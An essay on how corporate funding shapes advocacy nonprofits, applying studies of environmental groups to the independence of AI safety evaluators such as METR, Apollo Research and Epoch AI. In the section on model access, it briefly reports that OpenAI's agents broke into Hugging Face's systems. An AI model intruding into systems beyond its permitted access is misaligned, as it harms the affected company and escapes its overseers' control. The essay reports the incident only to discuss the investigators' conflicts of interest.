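When a company funds a nonprofit with similar views, the nonprofit may have changed what it tells regulators in return for the money, which Bertrand and colleagues call "comments for sale". Alternatively, the company may have chosen a nonprofit that already agreed with it, and the money lets that nonprofit speak more often. In this milder case the nonprofit is sincere, but the public hears more from it than it would have without the company.

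The increase in shared commenting fits both explanations. A gift could pay for staff to write a comment that the nonprofit already wanted to make, or it could lead the nonprofit to write one as a favor.

The closer wording is better evidence of a change, because a nonprofit that merely had more money would have no reason to sound more like its donor. The wording was also closer when the researchers compared only nonprofits of the same type, commenting to the same agency alongside companies in the same industry. For selection to explain this, companies would have to give just when a nonprofit agreed with them more than usual. The researchers doubt that companies can time their donations so precisely, but accept that they might. Selection remains a serious possibility because agencies announce their rules in advance and the effect on wording is small.

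The pattern was stronger for rules that drew many comments, and companies favored nonprofits with expertise in the relevant agency. Both findings suggest that some companies give strategically, but these companies could just as easily be funding nonprofits that already agree with them as paying nonprofits to take their side.

Leaked and published documents show that companies do both. In 1993 the oil company Mobil's charitable foundation recorded how most of the grants in its 1994 budget would benefit Mobil. It recommended $15,000 for a research station in Bermuda, partly because one scientist's findings there were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities". This was selection, because the findings came before the grant.

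In other cases, donations seem to have influenced an organization's position. The American Association of Pediatric Dentistry had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. It began to call the evidence "unclear" around the time it received $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation. The Florida branch of the NAACP, an American civil rights organization, received $225,000 from an electric utility and sent state regulators comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying material. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the branch had to support the utilities if it wanted the money.

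Companies can also select groups by no longer funding those that disagree with them. Peabody Coal had often given to the NAACP's St. Louis branch, but stopped after the branch criticized fossil fuels to the Environmental Protection Agency. A company that does this repeatedly will end up funding mostly groups that agree with it. Other groups may also learn from such cases what not to say, in which case the company is influencing groups as well as selecting them.

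These results suggest that most of the agreement between companies and the nonprofits they fund existed before the donations, and that the donations produced a smaller share of it. The difference matters to a nonprofit's leaders because a gift takes away some of the group's independence if it changes the group's position, but not necessarily if the company gave because the group already agreed. Chesapeake's gifts to the Sierra Club could have reflected existing agreement, changed the club's position, or both.

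The difference matters less to regulators. They may take a nonprofit's comment as a sign that people outside the industry share the industry's concern, when the nonprofit would not have commented without the industry's money. Bertrand and colleagues argue that this can lead to worse rules even if no one has changed position, and that disclosing the financial tie could reduce the harm.

The study provides little evidence about silence, because a group that stops commenting leaves no text to compare. Its method would miss a change like Save the Children's withdrawal from the soda tax campaigns. The researchers considered whether companies paid experts to keep quiet and say their results on expertise may help rule this out, but this evidence is much less direct than their evidence on what nonprofits did say.

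The 76% is also an average across many kinds of nonprofits, including environmental groups and groups with no stake in the subject they wrote about. The Center for Biological Diversity commented on more rules than any other recipient. A homeless shelter in Louisiana wrote to regulators in support of AT&T's plan to buy T-Mobile after receiving a donation from AT&T's foundation. An environmental group with a settled position on energy may be harder to influence than a local charity with no position on telecommunications. Gifts seemed to have less effect on whether research and policy groups commented, but this result was marginally significant at best.

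### How one partnership affects other critics

A partnership can also change how other groups treat the company. Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024), in *Ripple effects*, studied conflict and collaboration between 136 environmental groups and 600 American companies. They found that companies that worked with certain kinds of groups later faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits from the rest of the movement. Criticism from outside the movement, for example in the media, also fell.

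Conflict fell when a company's partner was well connected to other groups and had a reason to speak well of the company. It also fell when the partner was known for confronting companies and seemed authentic to other activists.

*The Allies Of Others* (Odziemkowska, 2019), an earlier version of this research, covers 118 groups over 25 years and calls the process "indirect co-optation". Favorable information about the company can spread through the partner's network, which Odziemkowska traced partly through people who sat on the boards of two groups. Activists who have no contact with the partner may also notice that a tough critic is now willing to work with the company and conclude that the company has improved.

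The effect of partnerships on conflict is hard to measure because companies do not choose their partners at random. A company might look for a partner when it expects trouble, which would make collaboration appear to cause conflict. Collaboration would appear to prevent conflict if groups agreed to work with companies whose conduct was already improving. Odziemkowska and McDonnell therefore relied on differences in willingness to collaborate, among both companies and groups, that were unrelated to conflict. If these differences make one company more likely than another to find a partner, a later gap in conflict probably comes from the partnership. The method fails if whatever made the company willing also affected conflict in some other way, and no statistical test can fully exclude this.

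The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Other groups may protest less because the company now behaves better, which is what a partnership should achieve, or because a respected group has vouched for a company that has changed very little. Scott Poynton complained that WWF's timber network gave companies this second kind of cover.

The result also complicates the "radical flank effect" that Hoffman described. If a moderate group's partnership leads other groups to stop confronting the company, it weakens the pressure that made the company willing to talk. Approval calms critics most when it comes from groups known for being hard to please, so these groups have the most to offer a company and the most to lose by partnering with one.

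### What the Deepwater Horizon spill cost groups that worked with oil companies

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico, caused the largest accidental oil spill at sea in history. *Bad Company* (McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes, 2021) used the spill to study what happens to a group when an industry it has worked with is disgraced. Groups that had collaborated with oil and gas companies before the spill lost public support, while groups that had fought them received more in donations.

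The study covered 500 activist organizations, according to *Bad Company*, a summary from UC Davis, where Pontikes teaches. Organizations that had collaborated with the industry lost an average of 61% of their contributions, while those that had fought it gained slightly.

The spill was a better test than most events because no group could have anticipated it when choosing its partners. Still, groups that worked with oil companies probably differed in size and donor expectations from groups that fought them. The recession had also hurt donations to environmental groups shortly before the spill, but it affected both kinds of group, so it does not easily explain why only one kind lost support. The 61% is best understood as the effect of being close to an industry during its worst scandal, and it does not measure the effect of collaboration in an ordinary year.

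Environmental groups then became less willing to work with companies in any industry, not just oil. Pontikes told UC Davis that there was a "broad, chilling effect" on collaboration. McDonnell and colleagues conclude that groups that work with companies cannot remove the risk entirely.

Refusing money from partners would probably not have protected these groups, since donors were reacting to the collaboration itself. Even an unpaid partner therefore has a financial reason to hope the company stays out of trouble, and could be tempted to play down early warnings. This temptation is an inference from the losses, since the study measured donations and collaborations, not what groups said about their partners.

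### Patents after conflict and after collaboration

Groups accept these risks because they hope to change what companies do. Odziemkowska and Zhu (2025), in *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation*, tested this with climate technology patents, including those on air pollution, alternative energy and energy efficiency. The study covers 500 large American companies and 136 environmental groups from 1988 to 2012, according to a summary by the business school Católica Lisbon.

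Odziemkowska and Zhu matched companies that activists had attacked or worked with on climate to companies that activists had left alone. The matched companies had similar climate patent records and similar relations with environmental groups beforehand, so later differences in their patents are more likely to be due to the activists.

Companies that activists had attacked went on to produce more inventions on the issue, mostly close to what they already knew. Companies that collaborated with activists produced more inventions that combined ideas from distant fields. Both effects were weaker when the collaboration came after a conflict. Odziemkowska and Zhu suggest that companies in that situation may want a partner more to restore their legitimacy than to learn.

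The published abstract gives no percentages. An earlier draft by Odziemkowska and Zhu, *Friend or Foe*, reported 7% more patent applications the year after an attack and 12% more novel patents with collaboration. The two versions describe the matching differently, so these figures are only a rough guide. In Rotman Insights Hub's *When opposites attract*, Odziemkowska cites a much larger increase of 300% to 400% in novel climate patents at oil and gas companies that worked with activists. That figure comes from early analysis of a single industry, and it would be a mistake to expect a similar increase elsewhere.

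Individual companies illustrate the pattern but do not prove it. Chevron averaged 18 green patents a year before Greenpeace sued and protested against it in 2009, and had 30 in 2010, according to Católica Lisbon. Some of the research behind the 2010 patents had probably begun before the protests. After Walmart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund on solar energy in 2007, its patents included one for a solar heating system.

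Research managers told Odziemkowska and Zhu that they pay attention to activists because activists can show where the market is heading. This would explain why attacks lead companies to invent, even when the attackers offer no technical help. Collaboration brings in outside knowledge, which could explain the more unusual inventions. But a company that already wants to try something new may also be more willing to work with activists, and matching companies on their past patents cannot fully account for such plans. A patent also does not mean the company used the invention or cut its emissions.

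Odziemkowska and McDonnell found that collaboration with one group reduces attacks by others, so it could also reduce the inventions that attacks bring about. A partnership might then produce more original ideas at one company while weakening the pressure on companies to work on the problem at all. No one seems to have measured this trade-off directly, but it is a good reason for a movement to keep some of its groups out of partnerships.

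### What carries over to AI safety groups

In all four studies, researchers observed the results of choices that the companies and groups made themselves. Pair comparisons, matching and a surprise disaster each remove some of the bias this creates, but none removes as much as random assignment would. Researchers have run a randomized trial on how auditors are paid, but no similar trial exists for gifts to advocates. None of the four studies measured whether money changes the findings of a group that tests a company's products, so they provide almost no evidence on the most important question for AI evaluators.

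The figures on donations should not be applied to AI, because Bertrand and colleagues could trace only gifts from corporate foundations, not gifts made directly by companies or large personal gifts by executives. Much of the money in AI safety is shareholder wealth, which often comes through a foundation without a company's name on it. Such money could have a larger effect than the study found, or a smaller one if the shareholder has no interest in a particular rule and no contact with the company's lobbyists.

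The problem for regulators does carry over to AI safety. If the same few donors fund five groups that give officials similar advice, the officials may count five independent opinions. Even if the groups are sincere, and the donors picked them for that reason, the officials would still overestimate how many people had reached that view independently.

The effect of a partnership on other critics probably also applies in AI, and could be stronger there because praise for a company spreads quickly in such a small field. An AI safety group should consider how its name will influence other critics of the company before it agrees to a partnership. This influence is not always a reason to refuse, since critics ought to worry less about a model that an evaluator has tested properly and found safe. The danger is that the partnership itself will reassure people before there are any results.

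An accident at an AI company could also hurt the groups that had worked with it, as the oil spill did. Environmental groups lost donations from a broad public, but many AI safety groups depend on one or two large funders, who may know enough about the work to stay. If one did leave, the group could lose most of its budget at once. Evaluators would also find it harder than environmental groups did to avoid companies afterward, because they need access to the companies' models.

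The findings on patents are the least certain to apply to AI safety. Environmental groups seem to have helped companies invent by bringing outside knowledge, whereas many AI safety researchers trained at the companies they now advise and may have less to add. An evaluator that has tested several companies' models could be an exception, since it may have seen problems that no single company has. The finding that collaborations had weaker results when they followed a conflict is more useful here, because it concerns companies' motives rather than their technology. If an AI company offers a partnership soon after being publicly attacked, the safety group should ask what the company wants to learn from the partnership and which of its plans could still change as a result.

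## Listing a safety group's ties to AI companies

An AI safety group can refuse all money from AI companies and still depend on them. METR refuses such money and is funded mainly by donations, but it makes heavy use of free tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for their models. Before a group considers a new offer, it should list everything it already receives from AI companies and from people connected with them. For each item, it should note who could withdraw it and how quickly, because the group has the most reason to please those people.

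### What belongs on the list

Direct grants are the easiest ties to spot. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants in August to 14 projects led by independent organizations. In November the company pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. A company cannot easily take back a grant it has paid, so its influence comes from money it has yet to pay. The list should therefore show how much of each grant remains unpaid and when it ends. When the Sierra Club broke with Chesapeake, it lost only the money the company had promised but not yet paid.

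Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Evaluation fees end with the contract, and a client who dislikes the results can hire another evaluator next time.

Shares can influence a group without the company withdrawing anything, because a damaging report could lower their value. The list should cover shares that staff and directors own, as well as the group's own investments. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch AI's *Funders* explains that any gains would give the group more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, and a diversified portfolio limits the stake in any one company, but Epoch AI still profits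 when the industry it studies does well.

A company employee may advise a safety group, or someone from the safety field may join a company's board. In September 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the move was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Any safety group that Christiano advises or funds should still list the seat.

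Past jobs at AI companies also belong on the list, although a former employer has little left to take away. The hope of a future job may matter more. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR competes with AI companies for staff, so some of its researchers could probably get jobs at companies they assess.

The table gives the usual answers to who can end each tie and how fast. A contract can change them.

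| Tie | Who can withdraw it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | The company | At the next payment or renewal |
| Evaluation fee | The company | When the contract ends |
| Computing credits and model access | The company | The same day, unless a contract requires notice |
| Grant from a company-linked foundation | The foundation's board | At the next payment or renewal |
| Grant from a large philanthropy | The philanthropy | At renewal, often after a year or more |
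| Shares | Nobody, but bad news can cut their value | Any day, once the company is listed |
| Board or advisory seat | The person who holds it, or the board | Immediately |
| Hope of a future job | The company | Without notice or explanation |

### Money that arrives through a foundation

The OpenAI Foundation may soon fund many of the groups that test OpenAI's models. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the foundation's "AI resilience" program, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for the program, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people. He included "independent institutions to evaluate model safety" among the things the field needs. The foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion across all its programs within a year.

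Much of the OpenAI Foundation's giving has nothing to do with safety. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in unrestricted gifts from the People-First AI Fund to 163 local nonprofits that provide services, arts or journalism. The fund had earlier paid out $40.5 million and then $9.5 million, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Counting this $100 million as AI safety funding would badly overstate the foundation's role in the field.

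Company money can also reach researchers through a government. OpenAI funded outside alignment research through a grant to a program run by a British government research body. A researcher who receives such money might list the government as the funder and overlook the company.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a different kind of funder because no AI company controls it. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the philanthropic vehicle of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the field's finances, estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research, or about $336 million since 2017. These figures are rough at best. The essay later gives $336 million as the foundation's total for all causes since 2011, so at least one of these statements is wrong. Two grants alone, $36 million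 to Redwood Research and $22.7 million to Epoch AI, would make up more than a sixth of that total.

Coefficient Giving has personal links to Anthropic. Carlsmith moved from the foundation to Anthropic, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced the foundation's grants. A recipient should list the foundation, not Anthropic, as the funder, because Anthropic cannot cancel the foundation's grants. It should note the links beside the grant, because they might make people at the foundation less eager to pay for criticism of Anthropic.

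A safety group can also be tied to AI companies by money it hopes to receive. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. This is a projection, and nobody knows how much of the money would go to safety, but a group that plans to use it to grow has a reason to hope the listings go well.

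A large philanthropy usually withdraws by declining to renew a grant. This gives more warning than a company has to give before cutting off model access, but the loss can be much larger. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites Redwood Research, whose revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, as a sign of how fragile the funding is. The drop may look worse than it was, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it, which can leave little revenue to record the next year. Redwood also still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for more than two years of spending at its 2024 rate. Because annual revenue can mislead, a list of ties should show when each grant ends.

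### Checking each entry

Lists of who funds whom circulate widely in AI safety, and some contain large errors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that a pledge by Anthropic's co-founders could be worth $37.8 billion and calls this roughly seven times Coefficient Giving's $336 million, when it is more than 110 times as much. Such an essay is still useful for finding possible ties, but a group should confirm each one before publishing anything.

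The best evidence of a grant is the recipient's own statement together with the funder's grants database or tax filing. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page on a website for grant seekers, names the Center for AI Safety among the recipients of grants from OpenAI's nonprofit. The nonprofit's tax filing would show whether it made the grant and how much it paid. The best evidence of shares, family ties and jobs is a declaration by the person concerned. For example, a list should include Karnofsky's marriage and job only if it cites his own disclosures.

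The list should also name the right payer. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* includes the OpenAI Foundation among the "companies" that fund the institute. The foundation is a nonprofit, and its own board would decide whether to stop paying.

Entries also go out of date. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from AI company employees within limits, but METR's *Why donate?* now rules out such donations.

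### Seven groups in late 2026

| Group | Main sources of money | Known ties to AI companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Foundations and individuals; a small contract with the European AI Office | Free tokens and model access; no company money | METR |
| Apollo Research | Fees from clients | Fees from companies it evaluates | Apollo Research |
| Epoch AI | $50.1 million in listed donations since June 2022, of which $47.8 million came from Coefficient Giving | Projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic; AI stocks | Epoch AI |
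| Redwood Research | $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving | Investigated an OpenAI incident using OpenAI credits | Stan and Time |
| Center for AI Safety | Nearly half of its 2022–2023 operating revenue from Coefficient Giving | Possible grant from OpenAI's nonprofit | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* and Kindora |
| SaferAI | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor | An Anthropic researcher on its advisory board | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
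| Youth AI Safety Institute | Companies, foundations and wealthy individuals | Funding from Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest | Common Sense Media |

The entries for METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and the Youth AI Safety Institute come from the groups themselves. Those for Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and SaferAI come from journalists and other outsiders, so they are less certain.

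METR names its donors on its funding page but gives no amounts. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced METR's first large funding, which came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. Its other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and keep its work accurate. The range of donors is reassuring, but without amounts an outsider cannot tell whether METR could survive losing its largest one.

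Epoch AI gives amounts for donations of $70,000 or more. About 96% of that money came from Coefficient Giving, and a single grant in October 2026 made up 45% of the total. Epoch AI is less open about its work for companies, which includes building the FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI. It names the companies and years but not the payments, and may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors do not subsidize companies.

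Apollo Research protects its independence by limiting what its clients can pay for. It refuses work where the fee depends on the result, and it accepts no grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in an organization must stay out of its evaluation. These rules do not reduce Apollo's need for repeat business, and its published norms do not give the share of its income that comes from each client.

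Tallinn's donations show why a group should trace its funding back to the original source. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in May 2021, has been an observer on its board, and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Epoch AI lists $600,000 from Tallinn and $646,000 from the fund as separate entries, and METR has received grants on the fund's recommendation. On its donation page, METR rules out gifts from AI company employees but does not mention investors.

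SaferAI rates AI companies on how well they manage risk, and Anthropic usually comes first. SaferAI's funding gives skeptics a reason to question that ranking. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is hard to explain as a favor to an investor. Anthropic may rank first because it does better than its competitors on these criteria. SaferAI publishes its method, so outsiders can check the scores, though the essay found no published policy on conflicts of interest.

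The Youth AI Safety Institute tests AI products that children use, including products its funders make. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that runs it, acknowledges this and says the institute has full editorial control over its results. According to a CNN story that KRDO carried, the institute began with a budget of $20 million a year, and its funders have no say in its research. Its public list of funders does not show how much each one gives, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the budget would disappear if Anthropic or the OpenAI Foundation stopped funding it.

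Common Sense Media has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press. So it has been willing to criticize a product whose maker is linked to one of its funders. It also rated Google's Gemini product for schools "high risk", although Google is not on the list of funders. A better test of the funding's influence would compare ratings of similar products from before and after the funding began.

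### Why model access can bind an evaluator that takes no cash

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned that using the credits could weaken the investigation. OpenAI could have slowed their work by cutting off the credits. An investigator who uses a company's models to study that company's models may also miss problems that the models overlook.

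A foundation could have solved the first of these problems by buying the $400,000 in credits, so that the investigators owed OpenAI nothing for them. A group should therefore list credits at their market price and work out whether it could afford them. Barnes has named free model access as one of METR's conflicting incentives, and several companies give METR this access for general research even when METR is not evaluating their models.

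Access to unreleased models and internal records has no market price. If one foundation stops funding a group, another can replace the money, but only OpenAI can let an evaluator examine OpenAI's unreleased models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies usually grant such access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public.

An evaluator that loses access to AI models can also lose donations. Donors support METR because it can tell the public things about these models that outsiders could not otherwise learn. If companies shut METR out, it would have less to report, and donors and skilled researchers might go elsewhere. A company can therefore put an evaluator's income at risk even if it has never paid the evaluator. It can do so without making a threat, by granting access late or to fewer models and blaming a busy release schedule.

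Working with AI companies can give an evaluator valuable access. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what non-public evidence METR disclosed. Some limit on disclosure is reasonable, since the evidence could contain trade secrets or help attackers. But this arrangement also gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the people who approve disclosures.

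Evaluators have some protection against losing access, because a company that shut out a respected evaluator after a critical report would look as if it had something to hide. An evaluator that works with several companies can also keep publishing if one of them leaves. These protections work best when the public knows what access the evaluator had, but confidentiality can prevent that. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and that they refer to it by a codename. A group with similar rules could have one trusted person keep a full list of the group's access and publish a summary once the models are released.

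### A sample list for an invented group

Fernhill Evaluations is an invented nonprofit with 14 employees and a budget of $4 million a year. It tests AI models and comments on proposed rules. Its list in December 2026 might look like this:

| Tie | Amount and dates | Who can withdraw it, and how fast | Could Fernhill replace it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant from a large foundation; a former program officer there now works at Company A | $2.4 million a year, ends June 2027 | The foundation, at renewal | Only partly, within a year | Grant letter; the officer's own announcement |
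| Grant from Company A's foundation | $600,000 a year; half still due in January 2027 | The foundation's board, before the next payment | Yes, within a year | Grant letter; tax filing |
| Evaluation fee from Company B | $400,000 a year, ends February 2027 | Company B, at the end of the contract | Yes, with other clients | Contract |
| Individual donations | $600,000 a year, including $150,000 from an early investor in Company A | Each donor, at any time | Yes | Donor records; the investor's declaration |
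| Credits from Company A | Worth $250,000 a year | Company A, the same day | Yes, for 6% of the budget | Account statement |
| Access to Company A's unreleased models | Two tests in 2026; no market price | Company A, the same day | No | Access agreement |
| Shares in Company A | Two employees; amounts on file | Nobody, but their value can fall | Staff could sell | Signed declarations, November 2026 |
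| Director who advises Company B | Since March 2025; unpaid | The director, immediately | Yes | Director's declaration |
| Job moves | Three employees came from Company A; one left for it in May 2026 | Company A can stop hiring from Fernhill | Does not apply | Employment records |

Fernhill depends more on Company A than on Company B, even though Company B is the only company that pays it directly. If Company B left, Fernhill would lose 10% of its budget on a date it already knows. Company A's foundation and early investor provide almost 19% of the budget, and the company supplies credits worth another $250,000. Company A could also end Fernhill's tests of its unreleased models in a day, and no other donor or company could restore those tests. Fernhill should therefore take the most care over its independence when it writes about Company A.

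## Deciding whose money to accept

A group that has listed its ties to AI companies should set a rule for new money before an offer arrives, because a large offer makes exceptions look reasonable. Some environmental groups refuse all corporate money. Others refuse it only from companies they work with or try to change, or only from certain industries. A group could also accept corporate money up to a fixed share of its budget.

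| Rule | What it protects | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all corporate money | Freedom to criticize any company | All corporate gifts, including harmless ones | Company wealth arrives through individuals and foundations |
| Refuse partners and targets | Freedom to criticize the companies the group deals with | Gifts from the companies most interested in its work | A donor becomes a target later |
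| Exclude certain industries | Mainly reputation | Little, if those industries would rarely give | The group comes to rely on an industry it left off the list |
| Accept up to a cap | Ability to survive a withdrawal | Everything above the cap | The group counts the company but not its staff or owners |

### How the rules work in practice

Greenpeace's rule is the easiest for outsiders to check, because a single corporate gift would break it. Gunther reports that Greenpeace worked closely with Coca-Cola and Unilever on cleaner refrigerants without taking their donations. But its *Fundraising Principles* allow grants from private foundations, whose money may come from company shares. Greenpeace refuses or returns large private gifts that fail its screening, so its protection against shareholder wealth depends on how well its staff do that screening.

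The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) has a practical reason for refusing fees from corporate partners. Gwen Ruta, who oversaw its partnerships in 2008, told Gunther that EDF wanted to share what it learned with the whole industry. A company that had paid for the work might expect to keep the results to itself. An AI evaluator that wants to publish has the same reason to be careful about fees.

WWF refused money from alcohol, tobacco and firearms companies, and tried to avoid those involved in nuclear power or animal testing. These exclusions probably did more for its reputation than for its freedom to criticize, since a conservation group spends little time on brewers or gunmakers. They did not cover Coca-Cola, which agreed to give WWF nearly $24 million to preserve river basins. WWF also advised Coca-Cola on its climate plan, then praised the resulting targets. The praise may have been deserved,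 but readers needed to know about the $24 million to judge it.

For an AI safety group, refusing money from the companies it targets is almost the same as refusing money from the whole industry, because a rule for advanced AI models affects every company that builds them. The group would still have to decide whether to accept money from chipmakers and cloud providers, whose sales depend on those companies.

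A cap suits groups that need corporate money. Companies provided about 4.3% of WWF's revenue in 2007, so a large group can have many corporate donors and still get most of its money elsewhere. Gunther does not report that WWF had set a limit. However, a group can exceed a percentage cap without accepting more corporate money if its other funding falls. A 10% cap on an $8 million budget allows $800,000 from companies. If other donors then withdraw $3 million, that $800,000 becomes 16% of the remaining $5 million.

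### The Environmental Defense Fund's policy, clause by clause

In 2016, EDF still described its rule in one sentence, saying that it took no funding from corporate partners. Its current *Corporate giving policy* is longer because EDF now works in Europe, China and India as well as the United States. Companies are a main source of charitable money in some of these places, and EDF says local donors help it win acceptance from policymakers.

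Four principles apply everywhere. The first is that companies, and foundations they control, must not donate expecting to influence EDF's positions. This is sensible but hard to enforce, because EDF cannot know what a donor expects.

The second principle bars gifts from fossil fuel companies and from other companies whose main business or environmental record conflicts with EDF's mission. The ban on fossil fuel companies is clear, but applying the rest requires judgment. The principle covers companies, not the people who run them, so it alone would not have stopped Chesapeake's chief executive from giving his own money, as he did to the Sierra Club.

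Under the third principle, EDF may refuse any gift, including one from an individual, that could hinder its advocacy, create a conflict of interest or harm its reputation, but it is not required to. The fourth describes the gifts EDF welcomes, such as those that further its mission, and excludes very little.

EDF's rules are stricter in the United States, where it does not actively seek corporate donations. It accepts none from companies it works with, or from companies involved in or affected by its American advocacy or lawsuits. Read literally, this excludes most large companies, since climate rules affect nearly all of them. But the policy has no waiting period, so a company could donate the year before a partnership starts or the year after it ends.

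EDF's *Cause marketing and fundraising requests* also invites American companies to involve their customers and staff in funding its work. It excludes EDF's partners, its opponents in court, companies that could benefit from its advocacy, and a list of industries that includes carmakers, chemical companies and electric utilities.

Outside the United States, EDF can accept corporate gifts after a review. A regional director must approve each one, and gifts from multinationals also need the executive director's approval. EDF still refuses money from companies involved in its lawsuits or advocacy anywhere in the world, and from companies that stand to gain directly from its advocacy. That last ban would have covered Chesapeake's support for the Sierra Club's campaign against coal.

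The policy lets EDF accept gifts from corporate partners abroad unless a gift comes with a favor attached or would make it harder for EDF to work with the company or influence it. The policy does not show that EDF has accepted any such gift, but the old one-sentence promise now holds only in the United States. An AI safety group borrowing from this policy should start with its rules for the United States, add a waiting period, and say who approves exceptions.

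### The Walton family's foundation and Walmart

EDF's policy covers foundations that a company controls, but not foundations that belong to a company's owners. In a 2012 article about EDF's work with Walmart, the New York Times said that EDF took no contributions from companies it worked with. This was true of Walmart itself, but the Walton Family Foundation, run by the descendants of Walmart's founder, had given EDF more than $53 million since 2004, according to Grist. Its $13.7 million grant in 2011 was about 15% of EDF's budget. The Times ran a correction after readers pointed this out.

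The Walton Family Foundation's board is legally independent of Walmart, as Nonprofit Quarterly notes. But the Walton family completely controlled the foundation, owned about half of Walmart's stock and held three seats on the company's board. Grist expected the family to receive more than $2.7 billion in Walmart dividends in 2012. The foundation began giving much more to environmental causes around when Walmart launched its sustainability campaign in 2005. In 2011, 46% of its environmental grants went to the Environmental Defense Fund, Conservation International and the Marine Stewardship Council, all of which had worked with Walmart. The council certified some of the seafood Walmart sold.

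EDF spokesperson Jon Coifman told Grist that EDF was less restrictive with individuals and family foundations because vetting every donor's investments and income would be "prohibitive." He also said EDF held Walmart to the same standards as any other company. EDF could reasonably decline to investigate thousands of small donors because of the cost, but not one that provides 15% of its budget. Checking only the ten largest donors would have been cheap and would have included that one.

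It is harder to tell whether the money affected what EDF said about Walmart. In 2013 ILSR, a research group critical of big retailers, counted $66 million in Walton family grants since 2005. It also listed a press release, two magazine articles and an online discussion, all within a few weeks, in which EDF supported Walmart's environmental work. But EDF's staff had helped design some of that work and may simply have believed in it, and the Waltons may have chosen EDF because they already agreed with it. A fair test would compare EDF's statements about Walmart with its statements about a similar retailer whose owners gave it nothing.

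A more general criticism, described in *What's It Like for Environmental Groups Working with the Walton Family Foundation?*, is that the foundation's corporate ties can lead it to miss, or appear to miss, opportunities for stronger regulation. The grants to EDF continued after the correction. Inside Philanthropy's *Here Are the Environmental Groups the Walton Family Is Showering With Cash* reports that EDF and Conservation International received almost 40% of the foundation's $93 million in environmental grants in 2013. InfluenceWatch, a site run by critics of such groups, lists about $10 million in grants to EDF in 2018.

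EDF's *Foreign donations policy* rules out money from "any sources" that could compromise its independence. This is broad enough to cover a family foundation or the Bezos Earth Fund, whose money comes from Amazon wealth, but the policy doesn't specify when such a gift becomes a problem. A clearer rule would depend on how much of the donor's wealth is tied to the company and how much control the donor has over it. By both measures, EDF would have treated the Waltons like Walmart.

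### What Anthropic's stock market listing could bring

AI safety groups will soon face the Walton problem on a larger scale. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by November 23. OpenAI has postponed its listing, probably until 2027, according to *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026).

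The table shows what Anthropic and its people might give to charity. The estimates use different share prices, so they should not be added together.

| Source | Whose money | Estimated value | When it could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | The company's | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable |
| Staff pledges | Employees' | $23 billion at about $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
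| Match on staff pledges | The company's | $53 billion at about $95 | No date given |
| Founders' pledges | The seven founders' | $112 billion at $83 | Partly after about 180 days, the rest within 365 |

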